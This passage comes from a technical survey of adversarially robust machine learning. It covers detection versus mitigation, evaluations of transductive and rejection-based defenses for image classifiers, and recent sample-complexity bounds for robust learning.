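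For classification, detection and mitigation are equivalent up to constant factors. A detector is a mitigator that never changes an answer. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the learner flags a batch if the mitigator does, or if the mitigator's answers differ from f's on more than a 4ε fraction of the batch.

For example, let ε be 0.1% and the batch contain 10,000 inputs. On a natural batch, f and the mitigator are very likely to make at most 20 errors each, so they differ on at most 40 inputs and the detector raises no flag. Suppose that f makes more than 70 errors on an adversary's batch. If the detector doesn't flag the batch, f and the mitigator differ on at most 40 inputs, so the mitigator makes more than 30 errors on a batch that it didn't flag, which the third condition makes unlikely.

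Unlike Tramèr's, this conversion is fast and involves no distance. But a mitigator may still flag a batch, so the conversion does not turn detectors into classifiers that always output a label.

Encryption can make it hard both to detect perturbed inputs and to label them. In one task from the later version, each input contains a public key, a visible bit and an encrypted bit, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. In natural inputs the two bits are equal, so a classifier that reads the visible bit is always right. The adversary picks both bits at random, so this classifier is then wrong half the time. No efficient learner can label the adversary's inputs noticeably better than by guessing, or tell them from natural ones, without breaking the encryption. A learner with unlimited time could do both by decrypting the bit.

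### A separation for generative tasks

The conversion from mitigation to detection fails for generative tasks because f and the mitigator can give different answers that are both right. Gluch and colleagues constructed a generative task where mitigation works but detection does not.

The training examples supply digital signatures that the parties cannot forge. An input of level k contains a short proof that whoever created it had k different signatures, and a valid answer must prove possession of at least k + √k signatures. Natural inputs have level k with probability 2^(−k), so high levels are rare. Half of the inputs are encrypted, which hides their level.

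Suppose the learner trains on 10,000 examples and keeps 2,500 signatures, and the adversary may draw at most 2,500 examples. The adversary can then produce inputs up to about level 2,500, which take 2,550 signatures to answer. A mitigator draws 400 fresh examples after the attack and takes 50 new signatures from them, so it can answer every such input without flagging any.

With detection, f's answers are final. The adversary starts with an input of level 1 and repeatedly feeds f's answer back to f as the next input. Each valid answer raises the level, and about 200 in a row would raise it from 1 to 10,000. But f must eventually fail, because it cannot prove more signatures than its training data support. The adversary encrypts the input on which f failed and submits it half the time, and submits natural unencrypted inputs the other half. On average, f is wrong on at least about a quarter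 of the submissions. The detector cannot read the level of an encrypted input or check f's encrypted answer, so the submissions look natural to it. The adversary can check f's answers during its search because the training examples include decryption keys that work for inputs the adversary encrypts itself.

The proof assumes secure signatures, short proofs that anyone can verify but reveal nothing beyond the truth of the statement, and encryption that allows computation on encrypted data and has separate keys for separate identities. The later version also changes the definition of detection so that the learner only has to flag attacks at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs. Detection still fails under this definition.

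A second task replaces signatures with steps of a long computation. It requires further assumptions, including that parallel processing cannot substantially speed up the computation. If training takes S steps, a mitigator needs only about √S more steps after seeing the input, up to a polynomial factor, while no detector limited to on the order of S training steps succeeds. Gluch and colleagues regard this as formal evidence that extra computation when answering can make a model more robust, as experiments with reasoning models had suggested. Both tasks are artificial, and the argument depends on answers that the detector cannot check.

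## 2020 to 2024: tests on image classifiers

Modern image classifiers are neural networks with far more weights than training examples. Error bounds based on the VC dimension exceed 100% for such networks, so they guarantee nothing. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether rejection and access to the test set help these networks.

### Handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested URejectron on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters. They trained on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters (a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t) and built two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each test set consisted of fresh lower-case letters from the same source.

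In one test set, the other half came from an attacker who could query the classifier. For each letter, the attacker found one image that the classifier got wrong and submitted 3,000 near-copies of it, each with one pixel changed by at most 4 of 256 grey levels. In the other test set, this half consisted of capitals of the same eight letters, and the training data included none of these capitals.

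The experiment used a simplified, single-round URejectron. It trained one model to tell training images from test images and rejected any image that looked too much like a test image. A separate classifier labeled the rest. This classifier was either a random forest or a small neural network, with error rates of 3.6% and 1.3% respectively on ordinary lower-case letters. On both test sets, a suitable rejection threshold gave few errors and few rejections of ordinary letters. Goldwasser and colleagues published these results as curves, without exact rates.

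They did give exact rates for SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns to reject but doesn't see the test set.

| Test images | Rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lower-case letters | 21.1% | 0.02% |
| Half capitals | 45.9% | 0.81% |
| Half repeated mistakes | 24.0% | 76.8% |

SelectiveNet handles capitals well. It rejected about 71% of the capitals, assuming it treated the lower-case half as usual. It fails on the repeated mistakes, as expected from the 2020 argument about repetition. The 76.8% probably describes the attacker's images alone, because even if SelectiveNet had accepted and mislabeled all of those images, they would make up only about 56% of its answers on the mixed set.

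The test was easy for URejectron because a model can quickly learn to recognize 3,000 near-copies of the same image. Goldwasser and colleagues presented the test only as a proof of concept.

### Why a defense that retrains is hard to test

Experimenters usually measure robust accuracy by attacking a fixed network. The attack uses the network's gradients to search for small changes to each image that cause errors, and the robust accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. This number is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might find more errors. AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, is a common choice.

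A defense that learns from the test set has no fixed network to attack. Suppose an attacker finds images that fool network A. The defense trains on those images and produces network B, which may classify them correctly. If the attacker makes new images to fool B, the defense trains on those and produces network C. The attacker therefore needs images that fool the network that results from training on them. Gradients are of little help, because the attacker would have to work out how a small change to an image affects an entire training run. An attack that ignores the retraining may fail only because of that omission, which makes the defense look more robust than it is.

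Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, set out what a fair test must specify:

- The attacker knows the whole defense except the random choices that it makes after the attack, such as the starting weights of a new network. The images therefore have to fool most of the networks that the defense might produce.
- Some defenses carry a network over from one batch of inputs to the next. The test must state whether the attacker can see it.
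- An attacker who collects many inputs before submitting them can also choose their order.

Their own attack runs the defense repeatedly, collects the resulting networks, and searches for images that fool all of them, because such images are likely to fool the next network the defense produces.

They applied it to four defenses. RMC adapts the network to each test image by training it further on the 1,024 most similar examples from a set of clean and attacked training images. DENT adjusts a few of the network's parameters to make its predictions on the test images more confident. DANN trains a new network whose internal features look alike for training and test images. TADV, which they proposed themselves, trains a new network by adversarial training, with fresh random choices, after the attacker has submitted the test set.

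The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. The middle column gives accuracy on images that AutoAttack made against a fixed network, and the last column gives the lowest accuracy under any attack in the study.

| Defense | Fixed network, no adaptation | Defense, AutoAttack images | Defense, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
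| RMC, ordinary network | 0% | 94.2% | 8.0% |
| RMC, adversarially trained network | 44.3% | 77.9% | 39.6% |
| DENT, best of seven networks | 58.0% | 64.4% | 59.3% |
| DANN | 0% | 66.6% | 5.5% |
| TADV | 45.3% | 72.1% | 54.1% |

RMC made the adversarially trained network less robust. DENT had seemed even better in its original evaluation, which ran AutoAttack directly on the adapting network. Repeating that test gave a robust accuracy of 78.8%, but DENT's real gain over the fixed network was 1.3 percentage points. When the attacker also sorted the images by label before submitting them, DENT's robust accuracy fell to 50.3%, below the fixed network's.

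Only TADV clearly helped, raising robust accuracy on MNIST from 86.6% to 94.3% against changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker prepared images against ten networks trained in the same way, but many of those images did not fool the eleventh network. This gain depends on the attacker being unable to predict TADV's random choices, whereas the theorems from 2020 and 2021 hold even if the attacker can predict everything the learner will do. An ordinary network might benefit in the same way if its owner kept it secret and attackers could not query it.

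### URejectron on traffic signs

Chen and colleagues also tested the single-round URejectron on photographs of ten kinds of German traffic sign. The classifier, a standard network called ResNet-18, was 99.6% accurate on normal images. Half of the test images were normal and half came from an attack.

URejectron worked as intended against a common attack that changes each pixel value by up to 8/255. It failed against another attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The altered images were so similar to normal ones that URejectron accepted many of them, and the classifier mislabeled those.

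In another test, the normal half consisted of slightly brightened photographs. The classifier labeled 98.9% of these correctly, but URejectron rejected them all. This is consistent with the 2020 theorem, under which only rejections of unaltered inputs count as false. But it shows that the theorem's measure can miss rejections that would matter to a user, since the brightness of real photographs often varies with daylight.

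### How to score a classifier that may reject

Tramèr's definition of robustness for detectors has the same gap, because it counts rejecting a clean image as an error but does not penalize rejecting an altered one, however small the alteration.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) showed that Tramèr's measure can be misleading. It examined CCAT, a 2020 method that rejects images when the network's confidence is low. On MNIST, CCAT rejected only 1.8% of clean images and had a robust accuracy of 75.5% by Tramèr's measure against changes of up to 0.4. But an attacker could make it reject 99.3% of the test images with changes of at most 0.02. If a self-driving car's classifier rejects a speed limit sign because of a speck of dirt, a human may have to take over.

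They therefore proposed that the cost of a rejection should depend on the size r of the change. A clean image has r = 0, and rejecting it costs as much as a wrong answer. The cost never rises as r grows, since larger changes are harder to classify correctly. One of their cost functions, for an attack radius γ, is

cost of rejection = (1 − r/γ)^t.

With γ = 8/255 and t = 2, the loss for rejecting an image is 0.56 after a change of 2/255 and 0.06 after a change of 6/255. A simpler loss function is 1 for changes up to some fraction of γ and 0 for larger ones. The attacker picks the change that maximizes the classifier's loss, by causing either a wrong answer or a high-loss rejection.

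Because the right cost function depends on the application, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of error rates, one for each fraction α between 0 and 1. A wrong answer counts as an error for any change of up to γ, but a rejection counts as an error only for changes of up to αγ. At α = 0 this is Tramèr's measure, and at α = 1 every rejection is an error, as in ordinary robust accuracy. The curve is enough to calculate the loss for any cost function that falls steadily from 1 to 0.

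They also tested a defense that, like Tramèr's detector, rejects an image if the network labels some nearby image differently. To see why this can help, suppose that γ is 8/255, the network labels every clean image correctly, and each clean image lies at least 6/255 from the network's decision boundary. Without rejection, an attacker may be able to fool the network on any image less than 8/255 from the boundary. Now let the classifier reject everything within 2/255 of the boundary. A change of less than 4/255 leaves the image outside this zone, so the classifier still answers correctly. A larger change can push the image at most 2/255 past the boundary, where the classifier rejects it.

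On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, each method was set to reject about 5% of the clean images that it would have labeled correctly. CCAT's loss was 72% when only rejections of clean images were penalized, but 100% when rejections of images changed by up to 0.4/255 (less than half a grey level) were penalized too. The new defense had a loss of 43% under both rules, and the best of the older methods had 50%.

### From Tramèr's reduction to a defense

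Tramèr had used the link between detectors and classifiers to cast doubt on published detectors. In *Two Heads are Actually Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same link to build a detector. They combined Tramèr's conversion of a classifier into a detector with the transductive learner from 2021.

In their theorem, the adversary may move each test input by up to γ. The learner has n labeled examples and sees n test inputs, some of which it may reject. It makes an error if it gives a wrong label or rejects an input that the adversary left unaltered. Suppose that some classifier in H has robust risk zero at radius 2γ/3. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every selective classifier that the learner can output has an error on the test set of at most

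(d·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

This is the same bound as in 2021, but the 2021 theorem requires a classifier that is perfect at radius 2γ, rather than 2γ/3. If no classifier in H is perfect at radius 2γ/3, the bound is twice the lowest robust risk at that radius, plus a term of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

The proof uses a point one third of the way from the original input x to the submitted input z. If γ is 0.3 and the adversary uses all of it, this intermediate point is 0.1 from x and 0.2 from z. Suppose the classifier h is correct at the intermediate point and gives the same label to everything within 0.1 of it. The learner accepts z only if h also gives a single label to everything within 0.1 of z. These two regions touch halfway between the intermediate point and z, so if the learner accepts z, its label is correct. The 2021 theorem, applied at radius 0.1, limits how often h is wrong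 at the intermediate points. It requires a perfect classifier at twice that radius, 0.2, or 2γ/3.

Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation. The learner sees z but not x, so it doesn't know where the intermediate point is. To be safe, it can look for a classifier that gives a single label to everything within 0.3 of z. Such a classifier is certain to exist only if some member of H is perfect at radius 2γ, as the 2021 result assumed. Otherwise the learner may find nothing to output, and the theorem then gives no guarantee. If the learner does find such a classifier, it is also constant within 0.1 of z, so the learner never rejects a test input and the theorem adds little to the 2021 result.

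Rejection matters in the theorem's other case, when only one classifier in H is consistent with any possible choice of intermediate points. Palumbo and colleagues give an example with two equally common inputs, −1 with label 0 and 1 with label 1. The adversary can move each by less than 1.5, and H contains thresholds at whole numbers. A learner that must always answer has an error of about 50%, because the adversary can move every input to 0. Once both inputs have appeared in training, only the threshold at 0 is correct within 0.5 of each. The learner therefore uses this threshold and rejects everything less than 0.5 from it. The adversary would have to move an input by at least 1.5 to get it across the rejected region, so every answer is correct. The learner also accepts all unaltered inputs.

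TLDR, the practical version of the method, keeps the structure of the theorem but not its guarantee. It first trains a network adversarially on the labeled images. In the second half of training, it also trains the network to give stable predictions around each test image, using the network's own predictions as labels. To decide whether to reject an image, it runs a standard attack with a quarter of the adversary's radius. If the attack changes the label, TLDR rejects the image. The attack may fail to find a perturbation that would change the label, in which case TLDR accepts an image it should have rejected.

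The rejection step works almost exactly as Tramèr's theorem predicts, even without access to the test set. On CIFAR-10, a small network, ResNet-20, had a robust accuracy of 56.4% at 4/255 without rejection and 56.4% at 8/255 with it. For a larger network, the figures were 60.2% and 60.1%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes, both figures were 30.7%.

### Results with rejection

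Palumbo and colleagues tested TLDR with an extension of the 2021 attack on retraining defenses. It is designed to produce wrong answers that the detector is likely to accept, and it leaves an image unaltered if the defense seems more likely to fail on the clean version. It lowered TLDR's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 73.9%, while AutoAttack lowered it only to 75.6%.

The next table compares the defenses on small networks, with changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy counts a rejected image as correct if the attacker had altered it. The last column subtracts all rejections, which gives a lower bound on the share of images the defense labeled correctly.

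| Defense | MNIST: robust accuracy (rejected) | CIFAR-10: robust accuracy (rejected) | CIFAR-10: correct labels, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 89.7% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Adversarial training with rejection | 96.8% (85.2%) | 63.4% (38.4%) | 25.0% |
| TADV | 94.3% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| URejectron | 72.1% (27.4%) | 14.5% (0%) | 14.5% |
| TLDR | 97.2% (12.6%) | 73.9% (20.8%) | 53.1% |

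URejectron did badly on CIFAR-10 at every setting, and the best setting in effect turned rejection off. With a low threshold it rejected nearly everything. An attacker can exploit this by leaving images unaltered, because rejecting an unaltered image counts as an error.

TLDR has the highest robust accuracy on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, however, it may have labeled no more images correctly than TADV, which labels every image. It did better there because it rejected many images that TADV would have mislabeled. This is valuable only if a rejection is much less harmful than an error. Robust accuracy is not very sensitive to whether a method rejects an image or labels it correctly. In another set of runs on MNIST, TLDR rejected 58.8% of the images instead of 12.6%, but its robust accuracy was still 96.7%.

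Most of the gain comes from rejection and little from the test images. A freshly trained network with neither had a robust accuracy of 51.6% on CIFAR-10 under the same kind of attack. Adding the test images to the training data did not change this. Rejection alone raised it to 72.5%, and the two together raised it to 73.9%. On MNIST, training on the test images slightly lowered robust accuracy.

In all four variants, the attacker could not see the final network. When the attacker could see it, adversarial training with rejection reached only 63.4%. Hiding the network therefore seems to have helped more than learning from the test images did, although the experiments may differ in other ways.

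TLDR did label more images correctly than TADV on CIFAR-10 when the attacker's change to an image was limited to a Euclidean distance of 128/255, instead of by a limit on each pixel value. TLDR had a robust accuracy of 84.5% and rejected only 0.7% of the images, while TADV had a robust accuracy of 81.3%.

TLDR must train again for every new batch of test images, and each run takes up to twice as much computation as ordinary adversarial training. Palumbo and colleagues recommend it for batches about as large as the training set, in applications that don't need immediate answers. Attacking it takes even more computation, because the attacker has to repeat the training many times.

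A better attack might still lower the scores. Palumbo and colleagues tested a version of their attack for fixed networks by planting weaknesses in a network and counting how many the attack found. A reliable attack should find at least 95%. Theirs found about 97% on CIFAR-10 but only 93.5% to 95.3% on MNIST.

### Comparison with classifiers that always answer

With a larger network, TLDR reached a robust accuracy of 81.6% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and rejected 11.1% of the images. On CIFAR-100 it reached 57.9% and rejected 17.1%. The best classifiers without rejection that Palumbo and colleagues cite reached 71.1% on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100. If every rejection counts as an error, TLDR's figures could be as low as 70.5% and 40.8%, slightly below the figures for those classifiers.

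The best classifiers have since improved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers tested with AutoAttack. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 75.3% and labeled 93.6% of clean images correctly. The best classifier with no protection against attacks labeled 99.5% of them correctly.

TLDR's 81.6% is still higher than 75.3%, but the two figures measure different things. The classifier on RobustBench labeled 75.3% of the attacked images correctly. TLDR is only known to have labeled at least 70.5% correctly, and its attacker was trying to avoid rejections. An attacker trying to cause rejections could probably lower that share.

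## 2022 to 2026: the sample cost of inductive robust learning falls from exponential to linear

After 2019, the known bounds for inductive robust learning were far apart. For classes of VC dimension d, the upper bound grew with d·d*, which can be exponential in d, while no lower bound grew faster than d. When d is infinite, the theory gave no upper bound, even for easy problems. For example, suppose each input is an infinite list of numbers, H contains the linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, and the adversary may change every number except the first ten. A learner can ignore the rest and then needs only as many examples as for linear classifiers in ten dimensions.

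### Learners that know the adversary only near their data

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, looked for the quantity that determines how many examples a given class H and perturbation set U require. They first showed that the 2019 learner can be far from optimal. Like adversarial training, it is a local learner, meaning it uses U(x) only for the inputs x in its training data.

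In their example, the inputs come in groups of three: a left point with label 0, a right point with label 1, and a middle point. In each group, the adversary can move either the left point or the right point to the middle, but not both. H contains every combination of labels for the middle points. A learner that knows all of U needs no training data, because it can give each middle point the label of the one point the adversary can move there.

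A local learner has to guess in every group missing from its sample. With m examples spread over 3m groups, at least two thirds of the groups are missing. The adversary can attack one of the two outer points in each missing group, and the guess is wrong half the time, so the average robust risk is at least 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6. This class has infinite VC dimension, so the example doesn't contradict the 2019 theorem.

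### The global one-inclusion graph

The optimal learner extends a method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994 for ordinary learning. Their one-inclusion graph has a vertex for each way that H can label n given inputs, and an edge between any two labelings that differ on a single input. Given n − 1 of the labels, the last one is uncertain only if two vertices match them, and an edge joins those two vertices. The learner directs every edge in advance and predicts the last label from the vertex that this edge points to, so it is wrong only when the edge points away from the correct labeling.

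Haussler and colleagues proved that the edges can be directed so that at most d point away from each vertex. If each of the n inputs in turn serves as the test input, the learner makes at most d mistakes, so its expected error is at most d/n. For thresholds on the line, d = 1 and the n + 1 possible labelings form a path. Directing all the edges the same way along the path meets the bound, since at most one edge then points away from each vertex.

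This method fails under attack because the learner receives a perturbed input z instead of x. Different perturbations of the same x lead to different graphs, and the learner may label these perturbations differently.

Montasser and colleagues therefore built a single graph for all possible data. Each vertex is a dataset of n labeled examples on which some classifier in H is robustly correct. Two datasets share an edge if they have n − 1 examples in common and their remaining examples have opposite labels but share a perturbation z. A learner that has the n − 1 common examples and receives z cannot tell which of the two remaining examples the adversary perturbed, so it predicts the label from the dataset the edge points to. If z has several possible originals with each label, the learner looks for a dataset whose edges to all those with the opposite label point toward it, and predicts the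 label of that dataset's remaining example.

The adversarial out-degree of a dataset is the number of its examples that have at least one edge pointing away from the dataset. When each of the n examples is left out in turn, the learner gets at most this many robustly wrong. The best choice of edge directions gives a learner whose expected robust risk with 2n − 1 examples is at most four times that of any other learner with n examples. This is because every learner implies a choice of directions, so none can do much better than the best choice.

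The graph also defines a dimension, D. It is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph contains, for every choice of directions, a dataset with an adversarial out-degree of at least n/3. A class is robustly learnable exactly when D is finite. In the realizable case, the number of examples needed is at least on the order of D/ε and at most on the order of

(D/ε)·log²(D/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε.

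For example, suppose that the adversary can replace any input with any other. Then all the examples in a robustly realizable dataset have the same label. If n is greater than 1, changing one label means the dataset is no longer robustly realizable, so the graph has no edges and D is at most 1, even if d is infinite.

The learner is impractical because the graph is usually infinite, and D is hard to calculate. In 2022, the best general bound in terms of VC dimensions was still about d·d*, but Montasser and colleagues conjectured that D is at most a constant times d. They also proposed a simpler dimension that doesn't involve directions. As of September 2026, it was still an open question whether this dimension determines the sample complexity.

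### Each perturbation fools few classifiers

Montasser proved the conjecture about d in August 2026, using a much simpler learner. It relies on bagging, a method that Breiman introduced in 1996, in which many classifiers trained on random resamples of the data take a vote. The learner repeats three steps about d* + log(1/δ) times:

1. Pick a random whole number t between n/4 and n − 1.
2. Draw t examples, with replacement, from the first t training examples.
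3. Run RERM on these t examples.

It then outputs the majority vote of the resulting classifiers.

The 2019 class of classifiers with holes shows why this works. With 1,000 points and 100 training examples, RERM may pick the classifier that has holes near exactly the unseen points. But no two classifiers share a hole, so a perturbation that lands in a hole is misclassified by only one classifier. Different resamples almost always miss different sets of points, so RERM picks a different classifier for each. At most one voter is then wrong at any input, and the vote is correct everywhere, even near the 900 unseen points.

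For the general proof, suppose the adversary had to choose one perturbation φ(x) for each input x before the learner drew its sample. Labeling φ(x) is then an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most d. RERM fits all perturbations of its training inputs, including the chosen ones, so by ordinary learning theory its average probability of error at φ(x) is about (d/n)·log(n/d).

Now let φ(x) be the perturbation of x that is most likely to fool RERM when the sample is random. This choice depends on the distribution but not on any particular sample, so the same bound applies:

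average over x of [ the largest probability, over z in U(x), that RERM is wrong at z ] ≤ about (d/n)·log(n/d).

The robust risk of a single RERM can be much higher, because the adversary picks z after the classifier is fixed. But the adversary can fool a vote only with a single z that fools at least half the voters. If each voter had its own fresh sample, the vote's robust risk would be at most about twice the average above. Montasser removes the logarithm with a sharper bound from the work on majority votes of three.

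The learner has only one sample, so it draws resamples from that sample. A resample of n − 1 draws from n examples misses any given example with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%. If at least half of the voters whose resamples missed an example are wrong at one of its perturbations, then at least 18% of all voters are wrong there. The bound on fooled voters, applied to the n examples, shows that this can happen for at most a constant times d examples.

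This also settles the conjecture. Any learner can be used to direct the graph's edges, with each edge pointing to the dataset whose label the learner predicts for z. The adversarial out-degree of a dataset is then at most the number of its examples that the learner gets robustly wrong when they are left out. If that number never exceeds L, D is at most 3L.

### At most 60d mistakes: a proof by counting

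In September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri published an independent proof in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. They form the vote from RERM's outputs on all 2^m subsets of the m training examples. A subset chosen uniformly at random keeps each example with probability 1/2, so they call the method binomial bagging. Both papers acknowledge that AI models helped develop the ideas.

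Suppose some classifier in H is robustly correct on all m examples. We leave out each example in turn, form the vote from the others, and test that vote on the example left out. Let q be the number of left-out examples that the vote gets robustly wrong. For each of these, we fix one perturbation at which the vote is wrong. The claim is that q is at most 60d.

**Step 1.** The vote without a given example uses only the subsets that omit it, which are half of all subsets. Since this vote is wrong at the fixed perturbation, at least half of those subsets, or a quarter of all subsets, lead to a classifier that is wrong there. This holds for each of the q perturbations, so the classifiers make at least q/4 errors on average.

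Let g be the share of subsets whose classifier makes at least q/5 errors on the q perturbations. Such a classifier makes at most q errors and every other one makes fewer than q/5, so

q/4 ≤ g·q + (1 − g)·q/5.

Solving for g gives g ≥ 1/16.

**Step 2: no pattern of errors can occur often.** Each classifier is right on some of the q perturbations and wrong on the others. By Sauer's lemma, classifiers in H produce at most (e·q/d)^d different patterns of this kind when q is at least d. At least 1/16 of all subsets lead to a pattern with at least q/5 errors, so one such pattern must come from at least a share

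1 / (16·(e·q/d)^d)

of all subsets.

But RERM is correct on every perturbation of the examples it was trained on. A subset that leads to this pattern must therefore omit every example on which the pattern has an error. There are at least q/5 of these, and a random subset omits them all with probability at most 2^(−q/5). It follows that

2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(e·q/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only like a power of q, so the inequality fails for large q. For every d, it fails once q reaches 60d, which proves the claim.

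Suppose that d = 10 and q = 600. By step 1, at least a sixteenth of all subsets lead to a classifier with 120 or more errors. There are at most 1.3 × 10²² patterns, so at least one in every 2.1 × 10²³ subsets must lead to the same bad pattern. Those subsets all omit the same 120 examples, but only one in every 1.3 × 10³⁶ subsets omits them, so q cannot be 600. When d = 10, the inequality already fails at q = 349. The constant 60 is needed for small classes, because the inequality allows q to be as high as 56 when d = 1.

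A fresh test example is no different from one left out at random, so the expected robust risk with m − 1 training examples is at most 60d/m. With d = 10, about 60,000 examples are enough for an expected robust risk of 1%. For the same d and target risk, the 2019 bound is between 117,000 and 36 million examples, ignoring its hidden constants. The bound on mistakes also shows that the dimension D is at most 180d.

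### From an average to a guarantee

A learner with low expected risk can still have high risk on some training samples. With d = 10 and 100,000 examples, the expected robust risk is at most 0.6%, but this bound alone implies only that the risk is below 12% with probability at least 95%.

Both 2026 papers improve on this with a technique that Aden-Ali and colleagues published in 2023. In the realizable case, Hanneke and Shaeiri form a separate vote from the first t examples for each t from m/4 to m − 1. The final classifier is the majority of these votes. Example t + 1 played no part in vote t, so it can serve as a fresh test of that vote. The proof considers these tests in two orders:

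- Forwards, each test is an unbiased estimate of the robust risk of its vote. With high probability, the total number of mistakes is therefore close to the sum of the risks.
- Backwards, suppose that one knows the first t + 1 examples but not their order. Each is equally likely to be the last, so the probability of a mistake in that test is at most 60d/(t + 1).

For d = 10 and m = 100,000, the backward bounds add up to about 600·ln 4, or 832 mistakes in 75,000 tests, an average of 1.1%. The final majority is wrong on an example only if at least half of the votes are wrong, so its robust risk is at most twice the average, or 2.2%. Allowing for chance increases this bound by a constant factor and adds a term of order log(1/δ)/m. The confidence level therefore matters far less than in the simple argument, where the bound is proportional to 1/δ.

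Up to constant factors, robust learning therefore needs

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε examples in the realizable case, and (d + log(1/δ)) / ε² in the agnostic case.

These are the rates of ordinary learning, and they hold for every perturbation set. No learner can improve on them for all perturbation sets, because robust learning is ordinary learning when U(x) contains only x.

The result is consistent with the 2018 finding that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning for a mixture of two Gaussians. Ordinary learning is unusually easy for that kind of distribution, whereas the new theorem compares ordinary and robust learning on their hardest distributions. In p dimensions, ordinary learning of linear classifiers already needs on the order of p examples in the worst case, more than the √p/log p that robust learning was shown to need for the mixture.

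### When no classifier is perfect

Montasser obtains an agnostic learner from the 2019 reduction, which adds a factor of log² n to the sample complexity. Hanneke and Shaeiri avoid this factor by changing how the voters are combined. A majority vote can have twice the average risk of its voters. This doubling doesn't affect the rate when the risk falls to zero, but it does when even the best classifier in H has a risk of 5%.

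Their agnostic learner keeps the share of voters that output 1 as a score. It averages the scores from different starting portions of the first two thirds of the data. It then uses the last third to choose the threshold above which it outputs 1. If R* is the lowest robust risk in H, the learner's robust risk exceeds R* by at most a constant times

√(R*·(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m.

For R* = 1%, d = 10 and m = 100,000, this comes to about 0.11%, ignoring the constant and the confidence term. The worst-case formula √(d/m) gives 1%.

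The proof compares each voter's errors on the examples it was trained on with its errors on those it wasn't trained on. On the training examples, RERM does at least as well as the best classifier in H. The two error totals differ by at most order √(dm). This is too large for the sharper bound, so the proof ignores the first α of the loss on each example, which reduces the excess to order d/α. Ignoring this loss raises the final risk by a factor of about 1 + 10α, and a suitable α balances the two effects. The learner doesn't need α, d or R* as inputs.

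### About d* calls to RERM

Running RERM on every subset is impossible, but a random sample of the subsets is enough. As in the 2019 learner, about d* voters closely reproduce the full set's vote shares at all inputs at once. The proof allows for the small difference by also counting examples on which the full vote is correct by only a narrow margin.

The dual VC dimension no longer affects the number of examples needed. The 2019 proof had to account for every training example the voters depended on, so each extra voter made the bound worse. The new proofs bound the risk of the full vote directly, so the number of voters affects only the computing time, which is also much shorter. The 2019 learner called RERM on the order of n^d times and had to run its boosting rounds one after another, while the new learners can make all their calls in parallel.

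In ordinary learning, a vote of three ERM outputs is enough, but Montasser proved that robust learning can require d* calls to RERM. For every d, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than d* calls can have robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has. This holds however the learner combines the classifiers it receives, as long as it can explore the class only through RERM.

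The simplest case is d = 1, where d* = 3 and the learner makes two calls. So many classifiers fit the training data that RERM almost never returns the perfect one. The input space consists of many blocks with the same structure, but each block's inputs are in a random order that the learner doesn't know. For any two classifiers that RERM returns, each block contains inputs a and b with the following labels.

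| Input | First returned classifier | Second returned classifier | All others, including the perfect one |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a test example comes from a new block, the adversary can almost always submit a if the correct label is 1 and b if it is 0. The two returned classifiers treat a and b alike, so the learner can't tell which is which, although a third classifier would distinguish them. If the learner gives them the same label, it is wrong on one of them, and if it gives them different labels, it has them the wrong way round half the time, so either way it is wrong on about half of the test examples.

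For linear classifiers, d* equals d, so the number of calls is modest. Each call can still take a lot of computation, and adversarial training only approximates RERM for neural networks. Long adversarial training can also lead to robust overfitting, where robustness improves on the training images but gets worse on new ones. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether a vote of adversarially trained networks would reduce this overfitting.

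For some classes, the learner can output a single classifier from H instead of a vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri use the projection number, the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of classifiers from H, some member of H agrees with their majority vote wherever fewer than 1/k of them are in the minority. For thresholds on the line, k = 2, because the median threshold agrees with the majority. When k is finite, a proper robust learner needs on the order of (k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples. The 2019 class that no proper learner can robustly learn must therefore have an infinite projection number.

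### Learning with tolerance

Before 2026, researchers could avoid the exponential bound by giving the learner an easier benchmark. In learning with tolerance, which Ashtiani and colleagues introduced in 2022, the benchmark is the best classifier at radius (1 + α)γ, where γ is the adversary's radius. In the earlier threshold example, γ is 0.1 and the best threshold is perfect at any radius below 0.15, so an α below 0.5 doesn't change the benchmark.

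Ashtiani and colleagues reduced the dependence on d to nearly linear, but their agnostic bound also grew with the dimension of the input space. In 2023, Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that a variant of RERM works with tolerance under certain geometric conditions. Ashtiani and colleagues then gave a simpler learner in 2025 that makes no special assumptions about H and outputs a classifier close to a member of H. For inputs with p coordinates, it needs about

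(d·(log d + p·log(1 + 1/α)) + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples, up to logarithmic factors. For images of 784 pixels and a tolerance of 10%, the term with p is about 1,880, and it multiplies d. The bagging theorems remove this term and need no tolerance. They also remove the factor of log k for perturbation sets with at most k members.

### What remains of the transductive advantage

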